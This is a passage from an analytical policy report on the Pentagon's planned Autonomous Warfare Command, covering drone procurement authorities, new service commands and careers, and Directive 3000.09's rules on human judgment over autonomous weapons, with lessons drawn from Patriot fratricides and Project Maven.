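Hegseth's best option without a new law is probably to use DRPM UxS, which already directs much of the services' drone buying. He could place the office under AUTOWARCOM's commander or give one person both jobs, as the head of Cyber Command has long also run the National Security Agency. The commander could then tell the Army which drone to buy, subject to the legal limits on DRPM UxS, and the Army's contracting officers would buy it with Army money.

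Shifting money between accounts would help only a little. Congress normally lets the Pentagon transfer several billion dollars a year, but only for unforeseen needs that are more urgent than the original purpose. A command that Hegseth announced a year in advance would be hard to describe as unforeseen. The Pentagon also cannot transfer money to something Congress has refused to fund, so it could not use this power for AUTOWARCOM if Congress turned down the request.

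With delegated powers alone, AUTOWARCOM could send engineers to the battalion with the jammed drones, organise a trial and choose the winning drone. But if the Army had no suitable money left that year, AUTOWARCOM's four-star commander would still have to wait for the next budget.

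## What changes for the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps

AUTOWARCOM would depend on the services for people as well as money. Hegseth said on 14 October 2026, on the panel with West and the service secretaries, that each service would set up a component command for it. The panel discussed the plan as a "generational change" (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

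A service doesn't need a new organisation for such a command, which supplies its forces to a combatant commander. It can give the extra job to an existing headquarters. The Navy's Fleet Cyber Command, for example, is also the Navy's component for Cyber Command. Hegseth's promise therefore does bind the services, but they could meet much of it by changing titles.

### The Army's Futures and Autonomous Systems Command

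The Army moved first. On 1 October, the day after the Quantico speech, acting Army Secretary Adam Telle signed a memo ordering the creation of the U.S. Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM). Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, reported four main orders:

- The vice chief of staff, the Army's second most senior officer, must set up FASCOM.
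- The Army's acquisition chief must put one office in charge of buying its priority autonomous systems.
- Army planners must work out how autonomous systems fit into at least six existing types of unit: aviation, armour, engineers, training, sustainment (mostly supply and maintenance) and fires (artillery, rockets and missiles).
- Personnel officials must add posts for drone and robotics specialists to all the units that could use them.

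Telle told Demarest that Hegseth had made it clear "we are done with the bureaucratic inertia holding back modernization" (*Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*, 2026). A memo of this kind usually takes more than a day to prepare, so the Army probably knew what Hegseth would announce.

Telle's memo didn't name a leader, a location or an opening date. On 13 October General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, settled part of this by renaming an existing headquarters, Futures and Concepts Command, as FASCOM. A three-star general will lead it, but the Army did not say who, according to *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command* (Lawrence, 2026). The headquarters already had a three-star commander, Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, so the Army doesn't need an extra general for it, which helps while Hegseth is cutting the number of generals.

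The Army had celebrated Futures and Concepts Command's promotion to a full command at Fort Eustis, Virginia, only eight months earlier. Its job was to work out how Army units should organise, equip themselves and fight years from now, according to Army Times' *Army marks elevation of Futures and Concepts to full command* (2026). It also oversees the Army's medical research command, whose work mostly has little to do with drones.

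FASCOM is the Army's component organisation under AUTOWARCOM, according to Myers (2026), in *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command*. It is an odd choice for a component command because it was a planning headquarters that mainly produced plans and experiments, not units ready to deploy. This suggests that the Army expects AUTOWARCOM to spend more of its time developing drone forces than leading them in battle.

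LaNeve's first tasks for FASCOM involve larger systems than the small drones that Drone Dominance buys, and are for corps, which can have tens of thousands of soldiers. LaNeve wants autonomous artillery and supply boats, armoured reconnaissance, surveillance aircraft and machines that clear a path through minefields and other obstacles. Clearing a minefield under fire is one of the most dangerous jobs in an army, which is an obvious reason to give it to a robot. Another project lets helicopter crews use a drone's sensors to find targets beyond the horizon.

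It is unclear whether a robot can breach a minefield yet. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, pointed out that Coco robots already deliver goods and concluded, "surely your Army can figure this out", according to Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026). But Coco's robots drive along city pavements, where they face no signal jamming or mines, so the comparison works better for carrying supplies behind the front line than for breaching a minefield.

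Scanlon reported that the Army must give priority to fielding these systems no later than fiscal 2028, which ends on 30 September 2028. Demarest reported a focus on buying them "this fiscal year", meaning by the end of September 2027. The Army could meet both dates if it starts buying in fiscal 2027 and finishes delivering in fiscal 2028. But if it has to wait for money from the fiscal 2028 budget, it will have at most 12 months to sign a contract and deliver. That is enough time for a product a factory already makes, but probably not for an autonomous minefield breacher.

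The plan is also politically vulnerable because Telle and LaNeve are both serving in acting roles, and their permanent successors could change the plan before most of the new units exist.

### Two managers for the Army's robots

Myers (2026) reported in *Army's new command plans to streamline autonomous warfare acquisition* that FASCOM is meant to simplify buying. But a separate official, the Portfolio Acquisition Executive for Autonomy, will make the purchases and have sole authority within the Army over its priority autonomous systems. The Army created six such executives in 2025, each for a group of related programmes, so this would be the seventh.

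The Army already had an office for this kind of work, the Capability Program Executive Office for Mission Autonomy, which it activated in February 2026, according to John (2026), in *U.S. Army Activates CPE Mission Autonomy*. One of the office's teams tests reconnaissance and breaching with the 1st Cavalry Division, another tests target identification and electronic warfare with the 4th Infantry Division, and a third tests resupply, surveillance and casualty evacuation with the 25th Infantry Division, according to the U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026). This arrangement is close to the link between engineers and troops that Project Agincourt is meant to create. The Army has not said whether the office will move under the new executive.

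The Army would have one executive in charge of its autonomous systems, but that executive would have to follow West's directions on many of them because they also fall under DRPM UxS. *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026) described the creation of DRPM UxS as a loss of power for the services. The arrangement could still be an improvement, because West would have one person to call instead of several.

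### Why drones need their own careers

Telle's order on personnel covers two existing specialties: 15X, for enlisted soldiers who work with tactical drones, and 390A, for warrant officers who serve as robotics technicians. Warrant officers are technical experts who usually stay in one field, while other officers move between commands and staff jobs.

An infantry battalion can teach a soldier to fly a small drone without creating a career field. But two or three years later, the Army moves that soldier to a unit that may have no drones. A specialty lets the Army find trained soldiers and send them to another drone job. It also lets them compete for promotion without giving up drone work.

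Adding an official drone pilot post to a unit lets its commander have a full-time pilot without taking somebody away from another job, such as carrying a machine gun.

As well as flying drones, robotics technicians will advise commanders on how to use autonomous systems in operations, according to Fletcher (2026) in *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*. The Special Forces' training chief thinks that drone pilots and mechanics are not enough, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation*. In the battalion with jammed drones, a mechanic could replace a broken radio, but warfighting acquisition also depends on someone in the unit recognising that every radio of that type has become useless and explaining the problem to engineers.

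The Army has very few robotics technicians. The first ten graduated at Fort Bragg on 2 October, according to *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* (Lawrence, 2026). Ten would be enough for two in each of the five active-duty Special Forces groups, but the Army plans to send some of them to experimental units that FASCOM supports. Telle can add posts to hundreds of units much faster than the school can train technicians to fill them.

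The Air Force's experience suggests that creating a career field doesn't guarantee promotion or retention. It has trained people specifically as drone pilots for more than a decade, yet GAO found in 2014 that they had generally been promoted at lower rates than other officers. Heavy workloads also made it hard to keep them. Soldiers will look at who gets promoted before they decide whether robotics is a good career.

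West and Strasiser were due to give all the services direction on robotics careers by 4 December. That direction will matter most to services that, unlike the Army, have not yet decided which jobs they need.

### The Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force

The Navy made its main changes before Hegseth announced AUTOWARCOM. It appointed its own portfolio manager for robotic systems in August and opened the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center in Virginia on 24 September. The centre will write doctrine, develop tactics, run trials and set up advanced training, according to Seapower Magazine's *U.S. Navy Establishes Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center* (2026). Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, said it would bring "operational coherence" to the service's work on drones, according to Harper's *Navy creates warfighting development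 center in Virginia* (2026).

The Navy has kept the buying and use of drones in separate organisations. The portfolio manager handles budgets, technical standards and purchases, while the centre finds out what works at sea and passes the results back. Hegseth wants to combine these jobs in AUTOWARCOM. The Navy's arrangement could achieve much of what he wants if the feedback is quick, but it's too early to tell. Rear Admiral Melvin Smith, who leads the centre, called its opening "just day one" and was still working out its structure and resources.

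The Navy does not appear to have chosen the centre as its component, though it might seem the natural choice. The centre belongs to U.S. Fleet Forces Command, and a rear admiral ranks below the three-star general who will lead FASCOM. The Navy has a head start on careers because it created an enlisted job, Robotics Warfare Specialist, in 2024.

It is not clear which organisation the Marine Corps will use as its component. The Corps shares a civilian secretary with the Navy, so the two could share more of their work, but Hegseth promised a component from each service. In January 2025, before Project Agincourt existed, the Marines formed an Attack Drone Team at Quantico to develop tactics for first-person-view drones.

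The Air Force's component is also unclear, as is how much of the service's equipment AUTOWARCOM would cover. The Air Force's best-known drone, the Reaper, can weigh more than 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kilograms), and the service is developing jet drones to fly beside its fighters. Both are much larger than the Group 1 to 3 aircraft that DRPM UxS manages. If AUTOWARCOM inherits the same limits, the Air Force will be one of the least affected services, even though it has the most experience flying drones.

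The Pentagon has not explained what the Space Force's component of AUTOWARCOM would do. All the satellites the Space Force operates are uncrewed and could be counted as drones, but DRPM UxS does not manage satellites, and AUTOWARCOM's approved mission does not clearly add them. The component might instead help drone units with satellite navigation and communications.

### An Army drone company in the Pacific

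In this hypothetical example, the Army sends a company of about 100 soldiers with small attack drones from the United States to the Philippines. The table shows who would be responsible for the company in early December 2026 and under the plans announced so far.

| Job | Today | Announced design | Decided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the soldiers | The Army | The Army, perhaps to AUTOWARCOM's standards | Partly |
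| Buying the drones | Army offices, under direction from DRPM UxS | The Army's new acquisition executive, or AUTOWARCOM if it gains the powers | No |
| Updating the software | Army offices and the manufacturer, under direction from DRPM UxS | AUTOWARCOM might coordinate fixes for all the services | No |
| Commanding the company in combat | Indo-Pacific Command, normally through U.S. Army Pacific, its Army component | Probably the same | No |

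Even training is more complicated than the table suggests. The Army has named Fort Rucker, Alabama, its centre of excellence for drone autonomy, but Task Force Easy is also working on tactics and standards. If the two teach different ways of attacking a tank, someone will have to decide which one the company uses. AUTOWARCOM could do that if the services agree to follow its standards.

Suppose the company's drones start losing their video link after three weeks in the Philippines because the enemy has changed its jammers. Today, the company would report the problem through the Army, and Army engineers or the manufacturer would look for a fix. A Marine unit on the next island might have the same problem and ask a different office for help. The strongest argument for AUTOWARCOM in this example is that one headquarters responsible for software could send the same fix to both units, and to Navy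 boats with the same radio.

Task Force Easy is already a candidate for some of this work. It leads part of Swarm Forge, a project of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to help drones cooperate near the front line (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy to enable drone tech*). But one group of engineers can work on only so many problems at once. If Indo-Pacific Command and units in the Middle East need urgent fixes in the same week, AUTOWARCOM's commander may have to choose between them, and Indo-Pacific Command could appeal only to Hegseth.

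A change would be most dangerous in combat. A commander in the Philippines has to keep drones out of the path of friendly aircraft and artillery, which is harder if a headquarters thousands of miles away controls them. AUTOWARCOM could leave missions abroad to the regional commanders, as Special Operations Command normally does, but its approved mission does not require it to.

The company could also end up under two Army component commands, FASCOM for AUTOWARCOM and U.S. Army Pacific for Indo-Pacific Command. This would be manageable if FASCOM prepared the company and then handed it over, but confusing if both commands tried to decide where the company goes and which missions it takes.

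### Central control or service control

Duplication is a problem. Senator Wicker's call for common standards and Sara Muiños's account of the failed joint radio are good reasons to put one organisation in charge of standards, but they don't show that the organisation has to be a combatant command or own any drones.

So far the reforms have mostly added organisations. Between the end of June and mid-October 2026, the Pentagon and the services created, ordered or renamed at least seven bodies for autonomous systems:

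- DRPM UxS
- the Navy's portfolio manager
- the Navy's warfighting development centre
- FASCOM
- the Army's acquisition executive for autonomy
- Task Force Easy
- Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare, formerly DAWG

Southern Command also has its own autonomous warfare command. AUTOWARCOM and up to four more components would be added to these. A new headquarters might eventually let Hegseth close some of the existing organizations, but the Pentagon has not published a list.

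Brandon Carr objects to central control, arguing that robots will become part of a soldier's own kit. The Army made a similar objection in 2024, when members of the House Armed Services Committee, including Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, supported a separate Drone Corps within the Army. Gabe Camarillo, then the Army's under secretary, preferred to integrate drones into units throughout the force. The Drone Corps was never created.

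Units also have reason to worry about losing equipment they need. In 2009 the Pentagon gave the Air Force sole control of the C-27J, a small cargo plane that the Army wanted for supplying remote troops. Three years later the Air Force proposed retiring the planes to save money. AUTOWARCOM would have less reason to neglect drones, since they would be its main job. But it might still prefer long-range attack drones to the cheap quadcopter that a platoon uses to look over the next hill.

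Ukraine created a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in 2024, but its ordinary brigades kept their own drone units. Telle's plan is similar in some ways, because it spreads specialists and machines through ordinary Army units while FASCOM develops new kinds of formation.

It seems most sensible for AUTOWARCOM's headquarters to set radio standards, share software fixes and negotiate large orders, and for battalions to choose their small drones and decide when to fly them, since they know more about both. How much changes for the services depends largely on whether they would have to hand over existing drone units to AUTOWARCOM, which Hegseth has not made clear.

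## Rules and testing for weapons that select targets

Battalions that choose their own drones would still have to follow a Pentagon-wide policy on how much those drones may decide for themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued that policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. The current text appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to all combatant commands, so it would cover AUTOWARCOM from the day it opens.

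The directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, and it does not require a person to approve each shot. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not say what level is appropriate. An officer who decides where and when to release a drone, and what kind of target it may attack, could arguably satisfy the rule without seeing the target.

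### Which weapons need senior approval

A weapon counts as autonomous under the directive if it can select and attack a target without waiting for an operator, even if an operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a particular group, such as a certain formation of enemy tanks, but not a general category such as "any T-72."

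Autonomous weapons normally need approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended and that lawyers have reviewed it.

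The directive exempts four groups from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and that target objects, not people
- supervised weapons that target objects to protect deployed drones
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

The table applies these rules to some of the equipment AUTOWARCOM might handle.

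| Equipment | Likely status | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed scouting drone | Outside the directive | No |
| Attack drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact | Probably outside, as a manually guided munition | No |
| Drone that homes in on a tank its pilot picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Supervised interceptor that picks out drones attacking a base | Autonomous but exempt | No |
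| Drone that searches an area for any tank and attacks it | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Probably outside, if it is not part of a weapon | No |

More than nine in ten of the items the Pentagon sent to Central Command in 2026 were counter-drone systems, so most of them probably needed no senior review. Exempt weapons still have to pass ordinary testing and legal review.

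The 2023 rewrite made the review process easier to follow. Breaking Defense reported that the new version added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but set no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

But the rewrite was not designed for a command like AUTOWARCOM. It makes the service secretaries, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of defence agencies responsible for developing and testing these weapons and submitting them for review. It treats other combatant commanders mainly as users, who must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in ways that its approval does not cover. If Congress lets AUTOWARCOM develop its own drones, the Pentagon should add AUTOWARCOM's commander to those responsible for testing.

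### The update that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so members of Congress may see a new version before the public does.

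NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This requirement is weaker than the directive's rule on human judgment, because someone who can only correct a weapon may have had no part in choosing its target. NSPM-11 neither orders the Pentagon to drop the older rule nor explicitly protects it.

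Trump also asked for standard methods of testing AI for national security, which officials had to submit for review by 3 October. These methods could matter more to AUTOWARCOM than a new definition would. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. The directive requires "rigorous" tests of weapons that use AI but leaves the detailed methods to other guidance.

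Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that NSPM-11 leaves accountability for AI with the military chain of command instead of outside regulators. The memo's accountability clause mostly covers free speech, bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and adds little on who should be held responsible when a drone kills the wrong person.

Limits set by AI companies are unlikely to fill the gap. In early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic had refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, so limits on these weapons depend more on the Pentagon's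 own rules.

### Reviewing a drone that changes every few weeks

Project Agincourt's public statements have focused on speed, scale and cost. Neither Vincent's account of the November memo nor AUTOWARCOM's approved mission mentions Directive 3000.09 or weapons review. This is weak evidence of neglect, since the memo is one page long and the directive applies even when it isn't mentioned. But the project promises to revise weapons quickly with frontline units and has not publicly explained who would check the revisions.

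An engineer might offer software to a battalion that keeps losing drones to jamming. The software would keep a drone flying towards a tank after the radio link fails. If the pilot picked the tank before losing the link, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The Pentagon only has to record why the drone is exempt.

The battalion then reports that the tanks often disappear behind trees, so the engineer lets the drone look for another tank when it loses the first. The software update may be small, but the drone now selects its own target. The battalion could still test it on a range, because the directive doesn't count tests and experiments as fielding. Using it in combat would require the senior officials' approval, even if the Pentagon still called it a prototype.

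The officials have to review a later version of the drone if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. A new battery wouldn't require another review, but a change made to counter a new kind of jammer might, and new jammers are one of the main reasons to revise drones quickly.

A drone that engineers revise every three weeks would go through about 17 versions a year. If one version in four needed a new review, with approval before both development and fielding, that drone alone would require about eight decisions a year by senior officials. They could reduce that number by approving a range of changes in advance, such as any radio or navigation update that doesn't change the permitted targets. That seems sensible, as long as someone other than the engineer decides whether an update falls within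 the range.

A new version of a weapon may still need tests even if it needs no new senior review. After a weapon's initial operational testing, the directive requires appropriate testing of further changes, with automated tools where feasible, to confirm that important safety features still work. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review reaches the field, its developers must also show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast updates can improve safety by reducing the time a dangerous fault stays in use.

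The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in an emergency. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision on notifying others of these waivers. Notification would be a useful check on AUTOWARCOM, because a command built around speed will often be able to describe its needs as urgent.

### Lessons from Patriot and Project Maven

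The Pentagon has decades of experience with weapons that automate part of the decision to fire. Tucker (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* that AUTOWARCOM faces a big task but is not starting from scratch. Two especially relevant precedents are the Army's Patriot air-defence system, which fires missiles, and Project Maven, which helps people find targets.

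On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both airmen. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not respond to an electronic identification request, and the Patriot crew, believing they were under attack, had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The British inquiry blamed the software's overly broad criteria for recognising such missiles and training that had not prepared the crew well for false alarms. It also found that the crew lacked a wider picture of the sky because some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and that the jet's identification equipment had probably failed. It concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed if the crew had waited.

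Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, and because the system was set to fire automatically, it fired without a separate order to shoot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended more human oversight. The research institute CNAS (2017) attributed the two incidents to a mix of human and machine failures. Keeping a human in charge is therefore not enough if that person, like Patriot's operators, has poor information and has learned to accept the system's output.

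Patriot defends bases against missiles and aircraft, which is close to the defensive work that the directive exempts from senior review. The exemption is reasonable because incoming missiles leave little time to think, but some of the best-documented fatal errors involved the kind of weapon that now gets less scrutiny. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that war, so even a very rare mistake had many chances to happen. AUTOWARCOM may oversee thousands of counter-drone systems near friendly aircraft, which would create many more chances for such mistakes.

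Project Maven began in 2017 to search drone footage faster than human analysts could. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants Congress to limit military AI, says the military reportedly used Maven with Anthropic's Claude during the war with Iran. ARI calls Maven the clearest available example of automation that improves accuracy in a supporting role. The program highlights possible targets, and people decide what to do about them.

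ARI also warns that such accuracy may not carry over to a new place. Image-recognition software trained on overhead pictures of Houston might do badly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different, and still assign high confidence to its wrong answers. AUTOWARCOM should therefore test software again wherever units will use it, because a good score at an American training range is weak evidence of how the software will perform in a Philippine jungle.

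Maven also exposes a gap in the directive, which doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons. If an officer approves hundreds of software recommendations in a day, each resulting strike may count as a human choice even when the officer had no time to examine it. In their CSIS analysis, Bondar and Mande argue for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. They are right that the software can matter more than the drone, but a very broad definition could require already busy Pentagon officials to review routine mapping programs.

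### Fewer people to do the testing

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to 46 people, about half its previous size. The office checks whether major weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The Pentagon also moved that year to wind down offices that work to prevent civilian deaths, including the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, has criticised making such cuts while the Pentagon is trying to field AI faster.

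Hegseth argued that the testing office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The services run their own tests, so halving the office doesn't halve the amount of testing. But the services want their weapons to succeed, which is why Congress created an independent tester.

The cut matters particularly for drones that engineers change often. Under the directive, the testing office sets standards for realistic trials and can order new trials when a weapon is changed after its initial operational testing. Warfighting acquisition would produce more of these changes, and fewer people would be available to decide which ones need a trial. Automated tests could do some of the work, but people would still have to design them and notice when the enemy does something the tests don't cover.

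Hegseth is also trying to speed up approvals for weapons that stop drones. A November memo was aimed at the lengthy process for buying and fielding them, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Delays can leave a base without interceptors and exposed to attack. But Patriot's history is a good reason to keep the tests that show whether an interceptor can recognise friendly aircraft.

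### Human supervision and jammed radio links

ARI's main argument, published in April 2026, is that a person who only watches a weapon and can stop it often provides little protection. Under pressure, people tend to accept what a computer recommends, and software can produce recommendations faster than anyone can check them. Critics raised a similar worry at a hearing in Washington in September (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

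ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must react immediately. Five seconds might prevent the most mechanical approvals, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and still made the wrong decision because their information was bad. ARI's other main proposal would help more with that problem by making companies document their training data and known failures before they could win a contract.

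Besides human supervision, the directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear information on what the weapon is doing, and procedures for switching its functions on and off. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI also require that people be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These rules address much of what went wrong with Patriot, if testers have the time and staff to enforce them.

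An operator can't use a switch once jamming has cut the link to the drone. ARI itself calls jamming the strongest operational case for autonomy, and a drone without some ability to act alone may fail when the link is lost. But ARI objects that nobody can then call the drone back if it makes a mistake.

How much autonomy a drone needs depends on where the jamming starts. If the enemy jams only the last kilometre, the pilot can choose a tank before losing the link and let the drone finish the attack, so the drone doesn't have to select the target itself. If jamming covers the whole route, the drone can still hit a bridge at known coordinates. A moving target, such as a missile launcher, is difficult because the drone would have to find and identify it alone.

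In that case a five-second window would be useless, and a commander would have to exercise human judgment before launch, when deciding what the drone may attack, where and for how long. If a weapon can't complete an attack within those limits, the directive requires it to break off the attack or request further input from an operator. With the link cut, the drone couldn't reach an operator, so it would have to break off.
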